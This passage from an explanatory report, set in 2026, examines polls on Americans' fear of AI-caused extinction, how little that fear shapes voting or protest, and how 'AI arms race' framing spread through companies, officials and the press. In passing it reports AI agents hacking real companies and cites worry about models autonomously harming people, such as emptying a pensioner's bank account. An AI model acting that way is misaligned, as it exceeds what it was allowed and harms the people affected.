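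In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) traces the warnings to a community that has worried about superintelligence for about 25 years and whose members now work at AI companies and at the organizations that check them. If Coxon and Hubinger learned to fear extinction from the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They may still be right, and they have seen systems that outsiders haven't. Duncan calls for outside supervision and for other researchers to reproduce the results, which would help whether or not the warnings are correct.

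Fear can also spread when there is no danger. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confesses that as a student he ran into a crowded computer lab and falsely announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and he couldn't stop the panic. But Cantrill knew he was lying, whereas Coxon and Hubinger seem to believe what they wrote.

### "What are we supposed to do about it?"

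One of the reporters in Forlini's group chat asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini couldn't find an answer in Coxon's posts. She complains that he didn't name a project to shut down or a leader who should resign, or offer any documents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

The complaint is a little unfair, because Coxon did suggest agreements between American companies to slow down, and possibly a temporary ban. But he appealed directly only to researchers at the companies, asking them to "call for different conditions". He told everyone else that they might be dead by 2030, but not what they could do about it. In Witte's model, this kind of message encourages people to avoid or deny the threat, and view counts can't show whether they did.

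The people who responded most visibly already had some power over the outcome. Researchers could speak out at work, senators could hold briefings, and chief executives could promise to let evaluators in. Ordinary readers could at least share the first post, which had 164,000 reposts by September 13.

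## How many people fear for human survival, and how much does it matter to them?

Polls are a better measure than view counts of how many people share Coxon's fear. In 2026 polls, between 27% and 73% of Americans expected or feared that AI would threaten human survival. Much of that range comes from how the questions were worded. Even the lowest figure is several times the share of voters who put AI among their top two issues.

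### One opinion, several totals

The lowest figure comes from The Argument, an online magazine that surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Of those voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

Two polls in September produced much higher totals. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of 1,202 adults surveyed from September 24 to 27 were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival".

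Each of the September polls offered several answers, so the total depends on where one stops counting:

| Poll | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Risk is "almost certain" | 17% |
| Public First | "Almost certain" or "significant" | 37% |
| Public First | "Almost certain", "significant" or moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | "Very concerned" | 38% |
| Quinnipiac | "Very concerned" or "somewhat concerned" | 73% |

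Headlines reported the 63% figure from Public First's poll, but only 37% of respondents called the risk significant or almost certain. A skeptic could use the same answers to report that 63% did not rate the risk that highly.

The polls also use words that imply different levels of risk. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage. The median answer was 15%, and 13% of people said zero. Someone who believes in a 15% chance would probably tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and tell Public First that the risk is at least moderate. They would not tell The Argument that extinction is likely, so all three polls could be measuring the same opinion.

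"Concerned" is the vaguest of these words. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Someone may answer "very concerned" because they think it will happen, or because they think it would be very bad, even if almost impossible.

Quinnipiac's question is also easy to agree with, because it is about whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, and people can agree with that without expecting humanity to die out. Monmouth University used similarly mild wording in February 2023, when 55% of Americans were worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", up from 44% in 2015.

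CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm includes things far less severe than extinction, such as a model emptying one pensioner's bank account.

### Who worries most

In 2023, liberals and conservatives gave YouGov almost the same answers about the end of the human race. They no longer do, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*:

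| | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points.

The nanotechnology experiment suggested that people with different values might disagree more as they learned about a new technology, and this looks like an example. Cues from political leaders may also have contributed. President Trump promotes AI as an economic priority and dismisses warnings about extinction, which could make his supporters less worried and his opponents more so. But two polls three years apart can't show when liberals changed their minds, or why.

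Many conservatives also worry about extinction. In Public First's poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a similar gap in concern about any technology ending the human race, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

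A study by Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between politics and people's overall concern about AI. It covered 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so a political division over one of them could easily be hidden in the total. Its statistical model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people, so someone's age, sex and politics are poor predictors of how much they worry about AI in general. Women and more spiritual people worried slightly more.

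People who are more familiar with AI seem more likely to worry that it will end humanity. In an early poll in its series, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all adults had this concern, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This doesn't mean that using a chatbot makes people afraid of extinction, because people who are interested in AI are more likely both to use it and to read warnings about it.

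These polls are all American, and Americans worry more about AI than people in many other countries. In 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with about one in six in South Korea. But Pew didn't mention extinction in its question, and people who are excited about AI at work may still fear superintelligence. Countries may differ less in how high a priority people give AI. In the Public First poll of 15 countries, just over a third of people put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, and about the same share of Americans called it an important issue in the 2026 election.

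### Did September 2026 change anyone's mind?

The Argument's June poll (27%) and Public First's September poll (63%) asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that fear of extinction grew in those three months. To measure a change, a pollster has to ask the same question both times.

Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and late September. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. If the March sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 4 points, so the polls could have missed a small change. The question is also a poor test of Coxon's message, because someone who had become terrified of extinction could still expect AI to be useful until then.

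YouGov asks about extinction itself, but its comparison covers more than three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one month. Worry was also rising before Coxon resigned. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern about AI had grown over the years and was still growing among young adults, who feared for their jobs. If an October poll had found more fear of extinction than a July poll, some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

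So these polls give no good evidence that the resignation made more people fear extinction. They can't rule it out either.

### Fear for humanity and fear for oneself

None of these pollsters asked people how likely AI was to kill them or their families. The closest questions were about daily life and work.

In the survey from late 2024, 36% of the 1,110 participants were concerned that AI would end the human race. At most 28% were concerned that advances in AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, since 72% said they were not. More people were therefore concerned about human extinction than about their own work, though the comparison is rough and some participants were probably retired and had no job to lose. Participants were also more likely to expect harm to society and the economy than to their own lives, which matches the pattern that Tyler and Cook described in 1984.

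People's answers about jobs and daily life can't show whether they also believe they would be spared from extinction. YouGov could find out by adding a question to a survey it already repeats. According to Our World in Data, that survey asks working Americans how worried they are that their own jobs will be automated.

### Where AI ranked in the midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation. Pollsters asked voters that autumn which issues mattered to them, so the period is a good time to examine how much AI mattered to voters.

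The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the shares who called each issue one of the most important in their vote:

| Issue | Share |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| War with Iran | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

A third of voters is a lot for a subject that hardly came up in earlier elections, but people could name as many issues as they liked. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three.

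AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between issues. In The Argument's survey, only 6% put it among their top two. On the eve of the election, Reuters and Ipsos asked registered voters which single issue would decide their vote. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves 13% for everything else, including AI, health care and the war.

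Voters in other surveys also put familiar issues first. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of the 3,917 registered voters in a Pew Research Center survey said the economy was very important to their vote, followed by the future of democracy (73%) and health care (68%). AI is not among the issues it lists as important to a majority. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were the leading issues in Gallup's October survey.

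Data centers were the AI issue that attracted the most political attention. In the same Gallup survey, 30% called data center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% said that limiting data centers was very important or the most important issue. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported building data centers in their area, while 8% liked such officials. Voters who oppose data centers may be worried about extinction, but they are more likely to be worried about their electricity bills.

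These lists don't show whether the people who call AI important are the ones who fear extinction. The Argument's survey does, because its 27% includes 25% who did not put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. The shares in each group who ranked AI among their top two issues are therefore

among those who think extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

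among everyone else: (6 − 2) / (100 − 27) ≈ 5%

Voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity are hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue. In a sample of 3,008, about 810 people expected extinction, and about 60 of them (7%) ranked AI among their top two issues. Because the published percentages are rounded, that share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, almost nine in ten people who expect AI to end humanity would rank at least two other issues above it.

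### What people do about it

The gap between what people say and what they do is even wider. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew about 300 people. Even if all of them lived in the city, they would be about one in 30,000 Londoners.

More people have contacted lawmakers. In Britain, ControlAI's supporters have sent thousands of messages. In Washington, the subject had made little impression by the spring. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey asking senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The staff were judging voters' priorities, not counting letters, and the summer's hacking incidents had not yet happened. Still, if they had received many letters about extinction, the 6% would probably have been higher.

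People also continue to use AI. In March 2026, 73% of Americans under 30 and 52% of those aged 65 and over said they had used it, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). Very liberal people were more likely than very conservative people to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). Liberals are now the more worried group, so fear may keep some of them from using AI often, but the reason could equally be dislike of the companies or their electricity use.

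Continuing to use AI is weak evidence that people don't mean what they say about extinction. Someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone would not become safer by giving up AI tools, because companies will keep building superintelligence even if they lose one customer. Protests and letters are better tests of sincerity, since they are meant to change what companies and governments do.

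### Why some people reject the warning

Most people who do nothing about extinction have never explained why. But Rethink Priorities did ask people why they disagreed with the one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. In 2023 the researchers showed it to another 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed:

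| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The researchers could assign several reasons to one explanation, and some people gave none of these.

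The most common objection is that other problems should take priority, and many of the people who raised it named climate change as more urgent. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still reject a statement that ranks it with nuclear war. Younger participants raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% to 28%), though the researchers found this difference while exploring the data and hadn't predicted it.

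It makes sense to prepare for a danger before it arrives, as people do when they buy smoke alarms, but many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think that their answer settled the matter. Some of them may have assumed that there would be plenty of time to react once AI became dangerous. That is a real argument, and the one that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to refute.

Only about 3% mentioned science fiction, although people who warn about AI often worry that their warnings will sound like it. But people don't always know their own reasons, and someone who dismisses the idea because it reminds them of *The Terminator* may find it more respectable to write that climate change matters more. The participants were also young, with a median age of 30. They gave their reasons years before AI agents hacked real companies, so fewer people may answer "not yet" now.

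### Why does fear lead to so little?

Some of the fear may exist only while a pollster is asking, since calling a disaster likely commits a respondent to nothing. In YouGov's early poll, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. People who gave such answers may have meant only that the disaster was imaginable. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes of extinction on YouGov's list, which suggests that some people worry about everything or tick the same box each time.

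Shallow answers would partly explain why people who expect extinction rank AI hardly any higher than others do, since a belief formed in ten seconds is unlikely to affect how someone votes. But not everyone can have answered carelessly, because people who use AI often or say they know a lot about it are much more worried than everyone else.

Other people may be afraid but see nothing they can do. Elections make this problem of efficacy worse. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Unlike voters who want lower taxes, who usually know which party to choose, voters who want to prevent extinction may find that no candidate has mentioned it.

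This is a good explanation of why people don't march or write letters, but it explains AI's place in the rankings less well. People can tell a pollster that AI is one of the two most important issues without having a remedy in mind. Some may take "issues" to mean things politicians are already arguing about, though, in which case the lack of a clear policy would lower AI's rank too.

Voters also worry about household costs. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that gasoline prices rose by 9.1% in September alone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 49% of Americans said their household finances had worsened since January 2025. People who can name only two issues may well choose the ones that are straining their finances, even if they are sincerely worried about AI. When Pew asked voters in July to name, in their own words, one issue they wanted candidates to talk about,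 29% named an economic issue, and about half of those mentioned the cost of living (Pew Research Center, 2026).

These priorities make most sense for people who think extinction is far off. A poll that measures only whether people think extinction is likely can't separate them from people who expect it soon. Pollsters could do so by asking those who say "likely" when they expect it to happen. If people who say "within ten years" also leave AI out of their top issues, more pressing worries would be a much weaker explanation for their priorities.

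Everyday experience may also make AI seem harmless. In June 2025, YouGov found that 48% of Americans had used AI to look up the answer to a question and 31% had used it to amuse themselves. Few people associate such uses with human extinction. But in a poll from the early days of chatbots, frequent users were more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI, so frequent use doesn't reassure everyone. Many frequent users at the time were enthusiasts who also followed the debate about AI's dangers, and the relationship may have weakened since ordinary people started using AI for everyday tasks.

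Experience with chatbots may influence which danger people picture. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most people who have used AI know it as a tool that acts only when instructed, so they may fear whoever instructs it. The usual remedy for a dangerous tool is to keep it away from criminals, but that would not stop a superintelligence from pursuing its own goals.

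Of these explanations, shallow answers fit The Argument's results best, and the lack of anything to do fits the tiny protests best. More pressing worries help explain both. The polls can't show how much each explanation contributes, because no pollster has tracked the same people's fears and actions over time.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the gap could close quickly. He compares AI to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until after it happened. Jain expects voters to treat AI as a theoretical danger until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters could respond to job losses after the first wave of layoffs, but nobody would be left to respond to extinction, so only a smaller disaster or a convincing warning could make voters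 prioritize it in time.

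## Where does the idea of an AI arms race come from?

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI could threaten human survival. Two days after Coxon's resignation, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if "we don't win AI".

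Officials and technology companies had been saying similar things for about nine years. They often speak of an arms race, but they don't always mean the same contest.

### What kind of race?

Strictly speaking, an arms race is a military build-up in which each country adds weapons because its rival does. Part of the AI arms race may fit this definition, since armed forces want AI for analyzing intelligence, steering drones and choosing targets. In 2015 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, warned that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea".

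People also use "arms race" for the competition between companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete to build the best models and hire the same researchers. Coxon resigned over this race, which could exist among American companies even if China had no AI industry.

Governments compete for economic and technical leadership. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country wins this contest by selling chips and software, and the losing country may still get richer.

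These races call for different policies. A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave chatbot companies free to compete, and a law that slowed those companies might have little effect on military drones. Calling all of these races an arms race makes competition for customers sound like a military contest. But they do overlap, because the same language model can write code for a bank and for an air force.

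### How the phrase spread

Before 2016, a Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results. By late 2018 it found more than 50,000, according to an article in *Foreign Affairs* by the researchers Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding.

Much of the alarm began in 2017, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player. Commentators later called the match China's "Sputnik moment". The same year, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A defense contractor and a think tank soon paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest over AI to the space race.

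Companies soon used the idea to seek government money and argue against restrictions on technology. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a 2017 meeting at which Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) Altman said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. At a 2018 Senate hearing prompted by a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

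The idea then became official policy. A national commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended increasing the Pentagon's spending on AI fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT was released the following month, many officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

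Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy but kept the idea of a race. His 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI.

In *Big Data & Society*, Kerry McInerney traces the phrase "AI arms race" from 2017 to 2023 and argues that it also draws on much older fears of Asia. American coverage often presents the contest as a clash between civilizations, which McInerney compares to the panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982, amid anger at Japanese carmakers, two white autoworkers in Detroit killed Vincent Chin, who was Chinese American. McInerney warns that talk of an AI race could again make people treat Asian Americans as agents of a foreign rival. McInerney interprets language found through daily news alerts, so the article can't show how common such language is.

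### How often does the press talk about a race?

*Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language that presents AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015.

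That doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that the alarm began in 2017, because coverage of AI was growing so fast that race language could become much more common and still make up a smaller share of it. CSET also counted rivalry between companies, which is older than the panic about China.

Most of the articles used arms race language to explain events. Some used it to call for change, and among Americans, these calls came most often from people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

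CSET repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted four ways of presenting it:

| Way of presenting AI | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| Mass unemployment | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
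| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was by far the most common of the four, but it appeared in only one or two of every 100 articles about AI. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four.

PR Newswire, a service that companies pay to distribute their press releases, was the biggest source of competition language, with 380 of the 1,702 uses. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for about 30% of uses, so journalists didn't write a large part of what CSET counted.

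The count is rough. The researchers looked for words such as "battle" and "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, which can't distinguish rivalry between superpowers from rivalry between software firms. The search would also miss a sentence about beating China that used none of the listed words. Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames* that research on political metaphors in general has inconsistent definitions and methods. The data also end two years before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the period in which race framing became official policy.

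### What companies have asked for

Transformer's investigation collects many cases in which a company or its allies used the race to argue for something they wanted. These are some of them:

| Who | When | What beating China was a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military | Early 2020s | Increase the Pentagon's AI budget |
| A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Reject a California bill that would have required safety tests |
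| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 2024 | Restrict China's access to advanced chips |
| Nvidia, which sells advanced chips | 2025 | Loosen those restrictions |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Build data centers faster and relax copyright rules for training data |

Amodei and Nvidia both cited the AI race to argue for opposite chip policies. Each policy would also help the company that proposed it, since Nvidia could sell more chips and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have fewer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* reports that critics suspected a similar motive when OpenAI and Anthropic warned about free Chinese models such as Kimi.

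Anthropic's case is unusual because the company also warns about extinction. In May 2026, four months before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the company published a 5,500-word paper urging the United States not to let China catch up. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, Anthropic warned of mass surveillance and said Chinese success would make AI safety harder to monitor. A person can consistently hold both views, for example by wanting a lead over China big enough to leave time for safety work, but listeners may remember only that America has to stay ahead.

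A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with no financial stake. Such people are scarce in this debate. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder also supported CSET and RAND, two of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy toward China.

### From a golf course to the voters

In September 2026 one of Trump's remarks took a typical route to the public:

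1. An official or a company makes a claim. On September 13, at Trump's golf resort in Ireland, a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) records the answer: the United States was ahead of China, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".
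2. The news repeats it. The next morning Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, put the slogan in a headline on the conservative site Townhall. A day later, Feng and Martínez (2026), in *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears*, brought the claim to public radio, whose audience leans the other way.
3. People use it as an elite cue. Few voters can judge how good Chinese AI is, but nearly all of them know whether they trust Trump. Those who do have a reason to believe in the race, and those who don't may doubt it for the same reason.

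Headlines favor short claims, and none featured Coxon's hope that China and the United States could agree on "mutual slowing". ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), a longer version of the same news agency report, includes the quote near the end.

Advertising can repeat a claim for much longer than the news does. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China on Facebook and television, aimed at the public. Later in 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the industry and opposes policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

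Journalists also use the idea themselves. AlterNet's *'China wins'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that called China's army "the winner" when the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products.

Even the AI industry's opponents may accidentally spread the idea of an arms race. *International AI Narratives Research* suggests that when campaigners use the language of war to describe AI but don't name an enemy, the public imagines a hostile foreign country. The industry's offer to be America's champion then seems like the solution. Campaigners who name the companies as the danger, as Coxon did, might avoid this.

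### The survival of the nation

Race framing includes its own survival claim, that slowing down would endanger the nation. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started an investment fund that bets on energy, chips and data centers. Senator Jim Banks warned in his office's *Exclusive* (2026) that if China wins, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), also from Banks' office.

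These warnings are less personal than warnings about the listener's own survival, because a country can lose its lead, or even its independence, while most of its people live. Politicians also rarely explain what being dominated would involve. But the danger is easy to picture because it comes from other people. The warnings also come with a remedy, and its efficacy, in Witte's terms, is high because American companies are already building AI as fast as they can and the listener only has to let them.

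Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that once technological leadership becomes a matter of national security, the government can treat slowing down as the dangerous choice. Safety rules and fear of AI then look like threats. Castro's *The U.S. May Lose the AI Race Because of An Unchecked Techno-Panic* (about 2019) argues that public anxiety about AI, including the fear that it might kill everyone, could cost America its lead. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports much the same complaint from Sacks.

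The two survival claims can be compared in a simple formula. Hurrying makes sense if

p × L > r × E

where p is the chance that China would win if America slowed down, L is how bad that would be, r is the extra risk of extinction from hurrying, and E is how bad extinction would be. Suppose E is 100 and L is 20. If p is 80% and r is 5%, the two sides are 16 and 5, so America should hurry. If r is 30%, the right side rises to 30 and it should slow down. It should also slow down if r stays at 5% but p is only 20%, because the left side falls to 4.

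The numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Trump says the warnings are about "things that won't happen". If he is right, r is zero and any chance of a Chinese victory justifies hurrying. MIRI thinks r is enormous whichever country hurries, so it wants an international ban and not just an American pause.

The formula assumes that America will win if it hurries, which isn't certain. It also treats p as fixed, although China may speed up because America does.

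### Is China in the race?

The main dispute about the AI arms race is whether China is trying to build AGI first to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody disputes that companies compete, or that the American and Chinese governments both want to lead.

Those who say the race is real point to what governments do. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *Is the World in an AI Arms Race?* argues that Washington, Beijing, Brussels and Moscow all act on the belief that the country with the best AI will lead the world. Countries also tend to impose export controls on rivals, not on trading partners they trust. But American budgets and export controls mostly show that America is racing.

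Chinese progress is better evidence. Fortune reports that some Chinese models match or beat Western ones on certain reasoning tasks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In June, Sacks put the gap at six to nine months and said that "every month counts," in an interview in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Trump said in September that the gap was about a year. A short gap makes slowing down riskier. With a gap of a year, America could pause for six months and still be ahead, provided China didn't speed up or copy American work.

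The gap in equipment is much wider. An expert quoted by Axios says no country comes close to the United States in building data centers or producing chips.

Skeptics point to the Chinese government's stated goals. Its main AI strategy, known as AI+, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries can use at once, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one big project. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, describe the results of this approach, including 18 fully automated port terminals and an AI system from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 260 hospitals. They still believe in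 a race, but one to put AI to use, and they think China may be years ahead in it.

Published plans are not conclusive, since a government could leave its most ambitious project out of them. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly say they want to build AGI. China's priorities may also reflect the resources it has. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong factories and plenty of data but fewer advanced chips. If chips became plentiful, the priorities could change.

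The evidence supports a rivalry over technology and trade, with a growing military side. Some Chinese companies may be racing to build superintelligence, but the evidence does not support the claim that the Chinese government is.

### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of racing. Countries that do race may cut corners on safety or come into conflict. The paper treats the talk as a danger too, because a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start, and its rival then has the same reason.

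There is a precedent from the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. It had fewer, but the belief helped drive a large American build-up.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries that when two countries distrust each other, one may mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. AI acts so quickly that there may be little time to find out. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposes a modest remedy: the two countries would exchange methods for testing AI safety, rehearse emergencies and set up a way to contact each other after an incident. They could do this and still compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline.

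Xiao works in a country that would benefit if America slowed down or lifted its export controls, so Chinese calls for cooperation deserve the same scrutiny as American calls to win. But talk of a race makes it harder for Chinese people who want limits on AI to argue for them. When the American AI Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance undercut those in China who were arguing for safeguards.

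Two days after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters he would rather not work with China on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading," he said, "you don't open it up to each other."

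## What do ordinary people believe about the race, and does race talk change what they want?

Trump said in September 2026 that he would rather not work with China on AI because the United States was leading. Few Americans believe the United States is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June, 12% said the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% said China was, 18% called the two countries equal, and 33% weren't sure.

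People who describe AI as a race usually warn that America would lose its lead if it slowed down. That warning doesn't apply for someone who thinks China is already ahead, though they may still want America to catch up.

### Who do people think is ahead?

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the United States was ahead (17% to 9%), as we would expect if some people take their cue from Trump. But 30% of Republicans said China was ahead, so Trump's view that the United States is ahead isn't the most common one even in his party. People who use AI chatbots were less often unsure than people who don't, but they were just as likely to name China (36% of both groups).

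Americans had a similar impression years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018 and asked each to rate either American or Chinese AI research. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% said the same of Chinese research. One expert estimate at the time put China's capability at about half of America's.

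A 2026 poll by Public First gives a very different picture. According to Futurism, 51% of Americans in that poll thought their own country was leading, 24% thought China was, and 25% didn't know. Those figures add up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't call it a tie. But that explains only part of the gap. Suppose everyone who told Pew Research Center that the countries were equal had chosen the United States instead, along with enough of the unsure to bring "don't know" down to 25%. The American share would then be

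12% + 18% + 8% = 38%

which is still well short of 51%. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the samples or other differences between the polls. When two polls in the same year disagree this much, many people probably don't have a firm opinion about who is ahead.

Public First also polled 14 other countries. Most people put China ahead in 11 of them, and the United States ahead in the other three, Japan, India and Vietnam. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* points out that the 11 include American allies, and that people who consider China the most capable don't necessarily trust it the most.

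### Does it matter to them who wins?

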